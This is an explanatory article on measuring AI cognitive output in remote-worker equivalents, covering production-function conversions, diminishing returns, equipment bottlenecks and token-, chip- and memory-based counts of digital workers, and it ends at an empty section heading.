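# Measuring AI cognitive output in remote-worker equivalents, and the problem of attributing output to AI alone

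## Background: cognitive output and why forecasters count it in workers

Cognitive output is the useful result of mental work that people or machines deliver through a computer, such as code, analysis, designs, text and decisions. When people did nearly all of this work, forecasters could start estimating how much a firm or country did by counting workers. AI systems now do a good deal of it too, mostly alongside the people who use them, and there is no agreed way to measure how much. One proposal is to state the amount in *remote-worker equivalents*, roughly the number of extra remote workers who would raise output as much as the AI does.

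The demand for such a number comes largely from people who forecast economic growth and the pace of research, because their arguments depend on the size of the workforce. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that the supply of labour limits growth. Nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double their stock of AI chips in that time, so if AI could fully substitute for workers, the workforce and the economy could both grow many times faster than they do today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same reasoning to science. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while better software and more hardware could together let the number of running AI systems grow about 25-fold a year. The paper plots both on one chart, using as its common unit the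 number of remote human researchers who would make an equivalent contribution.

Others use the idea more loosely. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with examples, including the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate that one developer's chips could run some 300,000 copies of the model GPT-4 at once, each producing ten words a second. Such an estimate counts copies of a program but not how much each copy gets done, which is harder to estimate.

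### Tokens, hours, dollars and tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the range of measures available. By mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher by use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers also wrote more code and ran more experiments, and the agents' success rate on their tasks rose. OpenAI notes that indicators such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because their relation to research progress is uncertain.

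A token count measures how much text a language model has read and written, in fragments of words called tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's model GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on programming tasks that take a person about an hour. In translation, the model uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to if converted into tokens. The number of tokens needed for a result therefore depends on the kind of work, and a wordy model gets a higher token count than a concise one that reaches the same answer.

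An agent's work can be measured in hours of running time or in the hours a person would have needed for the same job. An agent may achieve a great deal or very little in an hour of running time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* uses the hours a person would need to sort requests to Codex, the company's coding agent. By May 2026, 70.2 per cent of individual users had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than an hour. A request counts towards this figure whether or not the agent succeeded.

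Dollars measure what somebody paid for work, and that can differ widely for the same result. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does it. Valuing the work at its cost would credit the AI with between a hundredth and a fifth of the engineer's contribution for repairing the same program. Epoch AI also estimates that AI is getting cheaper by a factor of 13 a year, so a constant budget buys 13 times as much a year later.

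Money can still be a useful measure if someone measures performance separately. *Expenditure horizon* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, proposes plotting performance against total cost for people and for agents, to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective. Total cost includes tokens, computing time for experiments and human labour. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1 per cent of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The method works there because the contest has a built-in score, which most cognitive work lacks.

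A count of finished tasks is an imperfect measure of cognitive output, though it may seem the best candidate because it counts results rather than inputs. Tasks differ in size and value, and much of a job never appears on a list of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes an October 2026 test on the institute's own work in which leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed in the more open-ended parts. It is also often unclear who finished a task. At OpenAI, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

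Two reasonable measures of AI's share of the work at one company can differ about threefold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from Anthropic. AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, and in August they completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

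### Horsepower and the energy slave

Engine makers faced a similar difficulty three centuries ago, and they also described the machine by what it replaced. Thomas Savery, who built an early steam pump for mines, made the comparison in a 1702 passage reproduced in Ptak (2009), *The incredible and useless dog engines of 1895 and 1939 continued*. He imagined an engine that raises as much water as two horses working together. Because horses tire, a mine would have to keep ten or twelve of them to do the same work, and Savery advertised the engine by the larger number. Both numbers are correct, since the smaller one counts only the horses working at one time. The same difference arises when an AI system that runs day and night is compared with a person who works eight hours a day.

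James Watt turned the comparison into a unit for commercial reasons. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, he planned to live on a royalty, a share of the coal his engine saved, but some potential customers ran their mills on horses and had no coal bill to reduce. Watt therefore worked out how many horses his engine was worth. According to The Chronicle of the Horse, a mill horse walked a circle 24 feet across 144 times an hour, or about 181 feet a minute. Watt assumed, for reasons that remain unclear, that it pushed with 180 pounds of force. Multiplying the two gives 32,572 foot-pounds a minute, which he rounded up to 33,000.

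Horsepower leaves out nearly everything about actual horses. *Mechanical Horse-Power*, a 1906 article in Commercial Motor, calls the term misleading because the mechanical unit has one definite value and the power of a horse does not. This did no lasting harm because mechanical work has a physical measure of its own, a weight times the height it is lifted. Once engineers had settled on 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, they could test any engine against that figure without referring to a horse. Thinking has no comparable measure, so if two forecasters of AI output picture different workers, they have no underlying quantity they can use to settle the difference.

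The *energy slave* extends the idea from one engine to a whole economy. Buckminster Fuller, the American designer, introduced it in *Fortune* magazine in 1940. He divided the energy that industry drew from minerals and water by the energy one person can supply, and got 36 billion energy slaves, or 17 for each of the world's just over two billion people.

The result depends heavily on how much work the imagined labourer does. Fuller's worked 40 hours a week and supplied about 3 kilowatt-hours in that time, or about 156 a year. A Swiss exhibition in 2001 used a slave that delivers 100 watts around the clock, or 876 kilowatt-hours a year. The same amount of energy therefore equals between five and six times as many of Fuller's slaves as of the Swiss ones.

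More seriously, the count is based on energy consumed, whether or not muscle could have done the same job. No number of labourers could fly a passenger across an ocean in an afternoon. Counts of AI workers based on chips or tokens have the same weakness, because they convert an input into people at a fixed rate without establishing what those people could have achieved.

### Why the comparison is with a remote worker

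Remote workers and AI systems both receive instructions, files and messages over a network and send results back the same way. Neither can do physical work such as nursing, wiring a house or handling laboratory samples, so forecasters can compare them without estimating the value of the physical abilities AI lacks. Remote work is also sold by the hour and by the project, so forecasters can find out how much a given piece of work costs and how long it takes.

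The comparison requires the group with the AI and the larger group without it to get equally valuable results overall, so the AI system need not resemble a person. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current systems cannot do with any amount of computing, and that the systems are far quicker at other tasks.

Physical limits also constrain cognitive work, which often has to wait for experiments and other physical processes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A thousand extra remote physicists would not increase the number of hours a particle accelerator can run. A thousand remote-worker equivalents may therefore be worth much more in one field than in another.

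The count also depends on which worker is used as the unit. The same paper notes that the best researchers in certain fields get hundreds of times as much done as their colleagues. Chan and colleagues write that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The number would be larger, possibly much larger, if the unit were an average researcher.

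### One small team

Economists use a *production function* to relate inputs to output. Here, Y(H, A) is the output of H people working with an amount A of AI, with everything else, such as their data, computers and clients, held fixed. For example, suppose a team writes market reports and A = 1 represents a fixed monthly allowance of AI use. The invented figures below show how many reports per week are good enough to send out.

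| People (H) | Reports without AI, Y(H, 0) | Reports with AI, Y(H, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 |
| 3 | 24 | 30 |
| 4 | 28 | 35 |
| 5 | 30 | 38 |

The *marginal product* of a worker is the extra output from adding one more person with the rest held fixed, Y(H + 1, A) − Y(H, A). In the table, without AI, the first person adds ten reports, the second eight, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth two. This decline is called *diminishing returns*. In research, Chan and colleagues attribute it to people duplicating one another's efforts and to valuable work being hard to split into parallel pieces. They distinguish it from a slower process with a similar name, in which a field needs more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress because earlier ones used up the easier discoveries. This has happened over decades in computer hardware, agriculture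 and drug development. The decline in the table reflects the size of a team at one moment, not the state of a field.

Reports are easy to count, but for most thinking work Y has no obvious scale. In these cases, counting in workers has an advantage over the other measures. To say that a team with AI matches a larger team without it, one only has to judge that their results are equally valuable, without measuring how much value either team produced.

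Now suppose the team has three people, and AI raises its output from 24 reports to 30. The forecaster can convert the gain of six reports into workers using the team's average output or the number of extra people needed to match the gain. Without AI, the three people average eight reports each, so six reports equal three quarters of a worker. But a fourth person would add only four reports and a fifth only two, so matching the gain would take two more workers, which is more than two and a half times the first figure.

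It is also unclear whether the six reports can be credited to AI alone. The AI produces three usable reports a week on its own but adds six when it works with three people. The people and the AI make each other more productive, which economists call complementarity, and the table does not divide the 30 reports into a human part and an AI part.

An organisation that has adopted AI has to estimate what its output would have been without it. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest recorded level in August 2026 and that the rise went along with wider use of Codex, but the company's computing resources also grew substantially over the same period. Some of those experiments would have happened anyway. The number depends on what we assume the researchers would have had in place of the agents: perhaps the same computing resources and last year's software,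 or more colleagues, or a shorter list of projects.

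## The remote-worker equivalent: definition and conversion

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define the unit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper's main text, from March 2025, describes it only informally, but a footnote is more exact. There they count "effective remote-working human researchers" who would make the same contribution "absent frontier AI", meaning without the most capable AI systems of the time. In the notation used for the report-writing team, N is the number that satisfies

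Y(H + N, 0) = Y(H, A).

On the right, H people work with an amount A of AI. On the left, the same people work without AI but with N additional colleagues. Everything else, such as data and laboratory equipment, is the same on both sides.

The footnote also defines *parity*, the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, so that N = H. AI research effort doubles again when N reaches 2H, and again at 4H. Elsewhere MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity as the stage at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work in research that humans can, but this description does not follow from the equation. AI could meet either description without meeting the other. AI that does half the kinds of task in a field very quickly might add as much as doubling the workforce would, while people still do the other half. AI that can do every kind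 of task might add very little if there are only enough chips to run a few copies.

### Other versions of the unit

In a survey in early 2026, Anthropic staff reported a productivity gain of about 4x from the company's model Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several things such a figure could mean. One is *parallel labour acceleration*, the factor by which the company's staff would have to grow for it to do as well without AI as it does now with it, assuming the new staff had a similar mix of skills and already knew the company. A factor of X corresponds to N = (X − 1)H, so a fourfold gain in this sense means N = 3H. This unit is nearly the same as MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but its definition describes the added workers more fully.

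*Serial labour acceleration* is how many times faster the existing staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to manage equally well without AI. Redwood Research considers this much more useful than growing the staff by the same factor. Adding people creates extra work in dividing up tasks and keeping one another informed, which speeding up the existing staff does not. Redwood's low-confidence guess for Anthropic was a serial factor of about 1.55, far below four.

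The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a threshold instead of a count. Its *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI. In coding work, this means that Y(0, A) is greater than Y(H, 0), so AI without engineers produces more than engineers without AI. Parity is less demanding because both sides of its equation include engineers. One of the group's forecasters estimated in 2026 that AI was making engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and expected a factor of about 20 at the threshold. If making every engineer twice as fast raises output at least as much as doubling their number, then on that estimate coding had already reached parity but was still far from the threshold.

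Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* counts "digital workers" by comparing the tokens AI systems process in a day with the token equivalent of a person's reading, thinking and writing. The count covers only tasks AI can already do and, like any count based on tokens, measures an input to the work rather than its output.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no access to AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. This is close to the equation, and an answer of two means N = 1 for that respondent. It was one of three survey questions about the value of respondents' work, and the median answers to the three ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

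METR expected respondents to give larger numbers when asked about copies of themselves than when asked how many months the same work would have taken one person without AI, because copies would lose time coordinating. The answers did not clearly show this difference. Respondents may have assumed that two copies of themselves would get exactly twice as much done. If so, they did not answer the question as the definition requires. The sample was also self-selected, as only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded.

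### Choosing the reference worker

The word "effective" in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote implies an adjustment for ability but does not specify whether the standard is an expert or an average researcher. The definition could also refer either to copies of the present staff or to people an employer could actually recruit. The most able candidates tend to enter research first, so a growing profession has to draw on weaker ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, attribute about half of the apparent crowding in research to this decline in average ability. Copies of the present staff would not get worse as their number grew, so fewer copies than recruits would be needed to match a given gain.

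New recruits also have to learn the job and take up their colleagues' time while they do, so ten recruits might add nothing in their first month. Redwood Research and METR both avoid this problem by imagining people who already have the necessary knowledge. That makes the comparison cleaner, but no manager has been able to hire such people, so nobody can make the comparison from direct experience.

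Working hours matter less than in a count of running time because the equation holds the result fixed, so an AI that runs all night gets credit only for what it adds. The definition must still specify how many hours the reference workers work each week. If matching the AI would take 120,000 hours of their time each week, N is 3,000 for people who work 40 hours and 2,000 for people who work 60, assuming the longer week does not reduce their hourly output.

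The phrase "absent frontier AI" doesn't specify whether the reference workers may use older AI. Redwood Research allows either no AI or only the AI of 2020. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people produce 100 units of output without AI, 130 with last year's models and 160 with this year's, and that output is proportional to headcount. This year's models are equivalent to 60 extra workers if the reference workers have no AI, but only about 23 if they have last year's models, since each then produces 1.3 units. If the baseline is updated to newer models every year, measured contributions can shrink while the models improve.

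Even the meaning of "no AI" has changed. *Cyborg evals*, a LessWrong post, points out that almost all software engineers now depend heavily on language models. Without them, today's engineers would be significantly slower than engineers were before the models existed. If such engineers produced 0.8 units each in the example above, N would be 100 instead of 60. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether the baseline is people who have lost their usual tools or people who never had them.

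Anyone calculating N must also decide whether extra managers and computers come with the extra workers. This choice can change N more than any other, because it affects how quickly returns diminish.

### Converting output into workers

The conversion needs an assumption about how output grows with headcount. A common one is Y(H, 0) = H^λ, where the exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to headcount. When λ = 1, output is proportional to headcount, and when λ is below 1, returns diminish. If AI multiplies output by u, the equation becomes (H + N)^λ = u × H^λ, and solving it for N gives

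N = (u^(1/λ) − 1) × H.

Suppose AI raises the output of 100 people by half, so u = 1.5. When λ = 1, N is 0.5H, or 50 workers. When λ = 0.5, the exponent 1/λ is 2, and 1.5 squared is 2.25, so N is 1.25H, or 125 workers. Larger gains widen the difference:

| Output with AI divided by output without it | N if λ = 1 | N if λ = 0.75 | N if λ = 0.5 | N if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5H | 0.72H | 1.25H | 1.76H |
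| 2 | H | 1.52H | 3H | 4.66H |
| 4 | 3H | 5.35H | 15H | 31H |
| 10 | 9H | 20.5H | 99H | 315H |

To count as equal to the whole workforce, an AI must raise output by a factor of 2^λ. This means doubling output when λ = 1, but raising it by only 41 per cent when λ = 0.5, so the faster returns diminish, the smaller the required increase.

Estimates of λ are uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for research as a whole, so 100 times as much research effort in a year gives only about 30 times the speed. They cite some evidence that the true value is above 0.5. A commenter on the Alignment Forum essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* considers a value of 0.4, at which 50 times as many workers give only about five times the speed. Another comment there suggests that the penalty could be this steep because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same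 20 insights 50 times over.

In the formula, N also depends on whether Anthropic's fourfold figure is a parallel or a serial acceleration. If it is parallel, N = 3H whatever λ is. If it is serial, and working four times as fast quadruples output, then N = 15H at λ = 0.5. For a technical staff of 1,000, the same survey result could mean 3,000 extra workers or 15,000.

N can change with the size of the team too, even when the AI stays the same. The invented report-writing team from the background section has a fixed monthly allowance of AI. Counting part of a worker where the match falls between two whole numbers gives:

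| People (H) | Reports with AI | People needed without AI | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 14 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 23 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 35 | no number is enough | none |

The last row follows if the sixth person adds nothing, as the pattern of ten, eight, six, four and two reports suggests. Output without AI then never exceeds 30 reports, while four people with AI produce 35.

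A result for one person therefore does not carry over to a large group. PYMNTS's *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a trade-press article about a workplace study, describes one person with AI as equal to two without it. That comparison is for someone working alone, so a hundred people with AI might equal many more or many fewer than two hundred without it. Similarly, adding up answers to METR's question may underestimate how many copies a company needs, because replacing one team member with two copies causes little crowding, but replacing everyone this way causes more.

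N is the same for any team size and any λ in only one case, when each unit of AI can replace a fixed number of workers, a, in every respect. Output then depends only on the total H + aA, and N equals aA. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume something close to this when they let AI research effort grow in line with the number of AI researchers running. They call this assumption reasonable but open to disagreement. The replacement rate is not fixed for the report-writing team, where the same AI can be equivalent to anything from 0.3 of a worker to two, and for some teams has no equivalent.

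### When equipment is the bottleneck

Suppose L people share K units of computing equipment, and their output is

Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K).

With L = K = 100, output is 100. If the number of people grows while equipment stays at 100, the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero, and output approaches but never reaches 200. The *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.5 here, so people are a poor replacement for equipment.

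If AI raises output to 150, matching it without AI requires 1/150 = 0.5/L + 0.005, which gives L = 300 people, or 200 extra workers. If AI raises output to 190, the same calculation gives 1,900 people, or 1,800 extra workers. At 200 the equation has no solution, so no number of additional people would be enough.

Near the limit, small errors in measured output become very large errors in N. If a forecaster estimates output at 190, give or take 5 per cent, N could be anywhere from about 830 to 39,800. Few measurements of cognitive output are that accurate. Two forecasters could therefore agree almost exactly on a company's output and still report very different numbers of workers.

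An AI can pass the limit by making better use of the equipment. If it contributes as much labour as 300 people and makes each unit of equipment as productive as 1.5 units, output rises to about 218. Output has only slightly more than doubled, but N does not exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts gains of this sort in science, where abundant thinking could go into designing the most informative experiments a laboratory can run.

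The number of extra workers needed changes if they bring equipment with them. When people and equipment grow in proportion, output does too, so matching an output of 150 takes only 50 extra workers, 190 takes 90, and 200 takes 100. Holding equipment fixed makes sense for a company deciding whether to buy AI for its present offices and computers, but a government comparing AI with a new research institute has more reason to include the institute's equipment. A figure for N is hard to interpret unless its source states which comparison it uses.

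Research may or may not have a firm limit of this kind. Redwood Research models AI research progress as the speed of the staff raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, staff who work four times as fast make research about 2.15 times as fast, or between about 1.5 and 2.6 times with other exponents that Redwood considers plausible. This formula is a *Cobb–Douglas* function, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1. More labour always helps, but with diminishing returns, so every gain has a finite equivalent in workers. Redwood trusts the formula for increases of less than about thirtyfold and thinks it may fail beyond that. Forecasts of very advanced AI often involve much larger increases.

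### Results that more people could not produce

The output of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is hard to convert into remote-worker equivalents. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, this comes to 150 million researcher-years. Doing the work over 80 years would take about 1.9 million people. Doing it in one year would take 150 million, about 15 times the number of working researchers in the world, even if they could all work at once.

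Neither number is a proper remote-worker equivalent. The estimate concerns laboratory experiments, which remote workers cannot carry out. It also matches the number of protein structures, whereas the definition requires results of equal value. Many of the structures may interest nobody, and a smaller workforce could have started with the most useful ones. On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that experiments reveal details AlphaFold does not provide. The estimate shows that the contribution was huge by the standards of the older method, but it cannot give us a value for N.

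Some work cannot go faster with more people because each step depends on the one before. A thousand translators can finish a long manual overnight by dividing up the chapters, but a thousand mathematicians cannot divide up a proof if they must find the first step before they can know the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that future AI researchers will be able to focus on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. For a result that required this much sequential work, N would depend on the deadline, and there might be no N large enough to meet a deadline of a year.

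Ability can matter in a similar way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of participants analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to illustrate how an improvement in ability can be worth a vast increase in the number of people. One game against a crowd that voted on its moves does not prove that no crowd could have won. But an AI that plays at Kasparov's level is equivalent to one worker if the unit is a world champion, while possibly no number of club players would be equivalent to it.

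People and AI would also do different work. A reader of the Redwood Research essay pointed out in a comment that even a much faster staff would not write as much code as today's staff does with AI. Writing code by hand would still be laborious, so they would spend more of their time on other things. Anyone judging whether the two are equivalent therefore has to compare a company that has a great deal of code with a hypothetical one that has, perhaps, better-planned experiments. The definition allows this, since only the value has to match.

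### The case for keeping the unit, and the alternatives

Despite these problems, N has the advantage of not requiring a scale for output, which *uplift*, the ratio of output with AI to output without it, does require. Suppose two institutes measure the same research with different indices, and one index is always the square of the other. An uplift of 1.5 on one index is then an uplift of 2.25 on the other. But the institutes agree on which larger workforce would do equally well, so they get the same N.

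The unit also fits models of economic growth, which generally take the number of researchers as an input. A forecaster can add N to the number of people and apply the model's λ to the total. If AI raises output by half and λ = 0.75, the correct N is 0.72H, and the model returns the same 50 per cent gain. A forecaster who uses N = 0.5H instead gets a gain of only about 36 per cent, because the model applies diminishing returns to a figure that was not adjusted for them.

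Uplift is often the better measure for a single organisation. It doesn't require estimating the output of hypothetical extra workers, and it doesn't grow without limit near a bottleneck. In the equipment example, outputs of 190 and 200 are uplifts of 1.9 and 2. But people can easily confuse the uplift of one activity with that of a whole job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that AI did not speed up the other half. In a Cobb–Douglas model, researchers then get about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as much done.

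This estimate changes little if code and other work are better or worse substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so the eightfold increase in code implies that coding became at least 23 times as fast and freed many hours for other work. In the extreme case, where other work is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, so the observed increase would be impossible. The quality of the new code is a more serious uncertainty. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less, and AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, Kwa finds an uplift of only about 1.8 to 2.1.

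Because research also needs computing power, Kwa uses Redwood's exponents to estimate that 2.8 times the output per researcher makes research about 1.8 times as fast. So the same company in the same quarter has an uplift of 8 in code, 2.8 in researchers' work and 1.8 in research progress. Converting the 2.8 into headcount gives N = 3H at λ = 0.75 and 7H at λ = 0.5. Quoting the uplift lets readers convert it with whatever λ they think right, while readers given only N can't recover the uplift unless they know which λ was used.

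The gain from AI can be measured in money even when no number of extra workers would match it. Suppose each report from the invented team sells for $500 and a worker costs $2,000 a week. For a team of three, AI adds six reports a week, worth $3,000. Two extra workers would match this but cost $4,000, so a sensible employer would not hire them, and multiplying N by the wage overstates what the AI is worth. For a team of four, AI adds seven reports a week, worth $3,500, even though N does not exist.

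Most cognitive work has no such price, and asking people what AI is worth to them gives weak evidence. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. But employers receive much of the benefit of their employees' work, and answers varied so widely that some people offered more than their estimated salary. METR suggests asking employers instead, and making the choice real by withdrawing some respondents' access for a month.

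## Counting AI workers from chips, tokens and running time

N is defined by comparison with a larger workforce without AI, which nobody can observe. Many estimates therefore start from quantities that companies record or outsiders can work out, such as chips, tokens and the hours agents run. Forecasters must then convert these quantities into a number of workers, and their choice of conversion rate can change the answer by a factor of hundreds.

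### OpenAI's tokens in 2025

To count digital workers, Epoch AI divided the tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day by the number needed to match one person's working day. It estimated daily token production twice, once from OpenAI's hardware and once from its usage. Press reports suggested that the company's chips were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip that analysts often use as a standard. About 44 per cent of them, or 480,000 H100s, ran finished models, and the rest were used for training and experiments. Chips rarely reach full speed when they run a language model, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5 to 30 per cent of full speed, which gave about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. It estimated that GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations to produce a token, because the model probably uses 50 billion to 300 billion of its parameters (the numbers it learned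 in training) for each token, at two operations per parameter. The chips could therefore produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

For the usage-based estimate, Epoch AI projected that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, up from 2.6 billion in June 2025. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Customers who connect their own software to the model add perhaps 25% more, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

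As a check, Epoch AI compared this with Google's models, which reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or more than 30 trillion a day. This is a loose check because the total may include text the models read as well as text they wrote. The messages to ChatGPT also include everything people asked, whether or not anyone would have paid a worker to answer it.

The number of tokens to count for a human worker is harder to estimate. People think far more words than they speak or write, so Epoch AI used an estimate of the speed of human thought, 380 words a minute. Over eight hours this comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This result assumes that a worker thinks in words at full speed all day, and that a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token's worth of human thought.

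Tests by METR provide another exchange rate between tokens and human work. On software tasks that METR had timed people doing, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour the people took. An eight-hour day would therefore need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the 240,000 that Epoch AI attributes to a person. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would match 2.4 million to 24 million workers. METR's rate is better for programming because it comes from tasks that both people and the model did, but it may be far too high for other work, such as translation.

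Epoch AI did not know which rate suited the average task, so it combined the different rates. The median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Anyone who repeats the calculation for today's agents also has to decide which tokens to count, because an agent resends its instructions and the history of its work to the model at every step. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. OpenRouter attributed 7.3 trillion tokens to agents and 1.4 trillion to human users, and most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. If a forecaster divided the agents' total by 240,000, an agent that reread a long file 50 times would count as many more workers than one that read it once and remembered it.

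### Using the brain as the exchange rate

An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. A common estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 a day. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would then be equivalent to roughly 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only about 70 times.

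| What one person's working day is taken to require | Digital workers at OpenAI in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, from the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 tokens, the low figure from METR's tasks | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens, the high figure from METR's tasks | 2.4 million |
| The computation of one brain for a day | about 100,000 |

The brain method gives such a low number because it assumes that a day's work takes much more computation. GPT-5 can write 240,000 tokens with at most 1.4 × 10^17 operations, about one six-hundredth of the brain's daily total. Part of the difference arises because the calculation counts the brain's activity over all 24 hours. Counting only an eight-hour workday would triple the number of workers to about 350,000.

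A larger problem is that nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, or whether an AI system needs the same number to do the same work, so the method could greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of AI workers. The token method is at least based on the compute the model actually uses, and METR's rate also reflects what the model achieved with that compute.

The count also depends on how a forecaster defines a digital worker. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, defines a digital employee as an agent that works on its own for 40 hours a week. This definition excludes tools such as ChatGPT, which reply and then wait for the next instruction, and is stricter than one based on a share of ChatGPT's messages.

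### Memory chips and the agents they can run

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a worldwide estimate that starts from memory chips. To write each token, a processor must read the model's parameters and the session's history from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. For the same reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) used memory speed to count research agents. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor, is also in short supply, which limits how many processors manufacturers can make.

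Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the calculation. Epoch AI calculated how many processors equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 the projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 would supply, then multiplied that by the number of agents each processor could run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as between 33 million and 171 million agents running at the same time on the most capable models.

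Li and Bye convert these agents into full-time employees by comparing hours. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so the agents would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, supplying as many hours as about 8 billion full-time employees.

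The number of agents per processor comes from tests of how well hardware serves many sessions at once. One benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded coding sessions, including their pauses to use tools. According to NVIDIA, the score is the number of sessions the hardware can sustain while starting each reply and producing tokens fast enough to meet set targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 processor running DeepSeek V4 Pro sustained 57.5 agents, while an older H200 sustained only 1.4. If Epoch AI used a rate similar to the GB300's, its 1.9 billion agents correspond to about 33 million processors, though each could run only one to five agents on a frontier model.

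Since the sessions are recordings, the benchmark measures how fast the hardware can produce text, not the quality of the text. A lower speed target also raises the count of agents, and therefore of "employees", because an operator can usually run more sessions on the same processor when each is slower. Each agent then gets less done in an hour. The 2025 method counts tokens, so faster sessions increase its count instead.

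Not all this hardware will run agents. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could postpone its use, and companies will need some of it for training and experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that 20 per cent of the hardware does work that customers pay for. Applying the same share to the employee figures lowers the range to between 28 million and 140 million.

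The number of processors is uncertain too. Companies do not report sales of each chip, so Epoch AI, in a related analysis of the supply chain, infers how many they sold from their revenue and estimated average prices.

Counts based on arithmetic speed alone would also miss much of the recent growth. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The index behind this result, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips. A forecast that assumed the number of agents grows as fast as arithmetic capacity would have been too low by a factor of about 1.8 after one year.

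### Running time inside OpenAI and Anthropic

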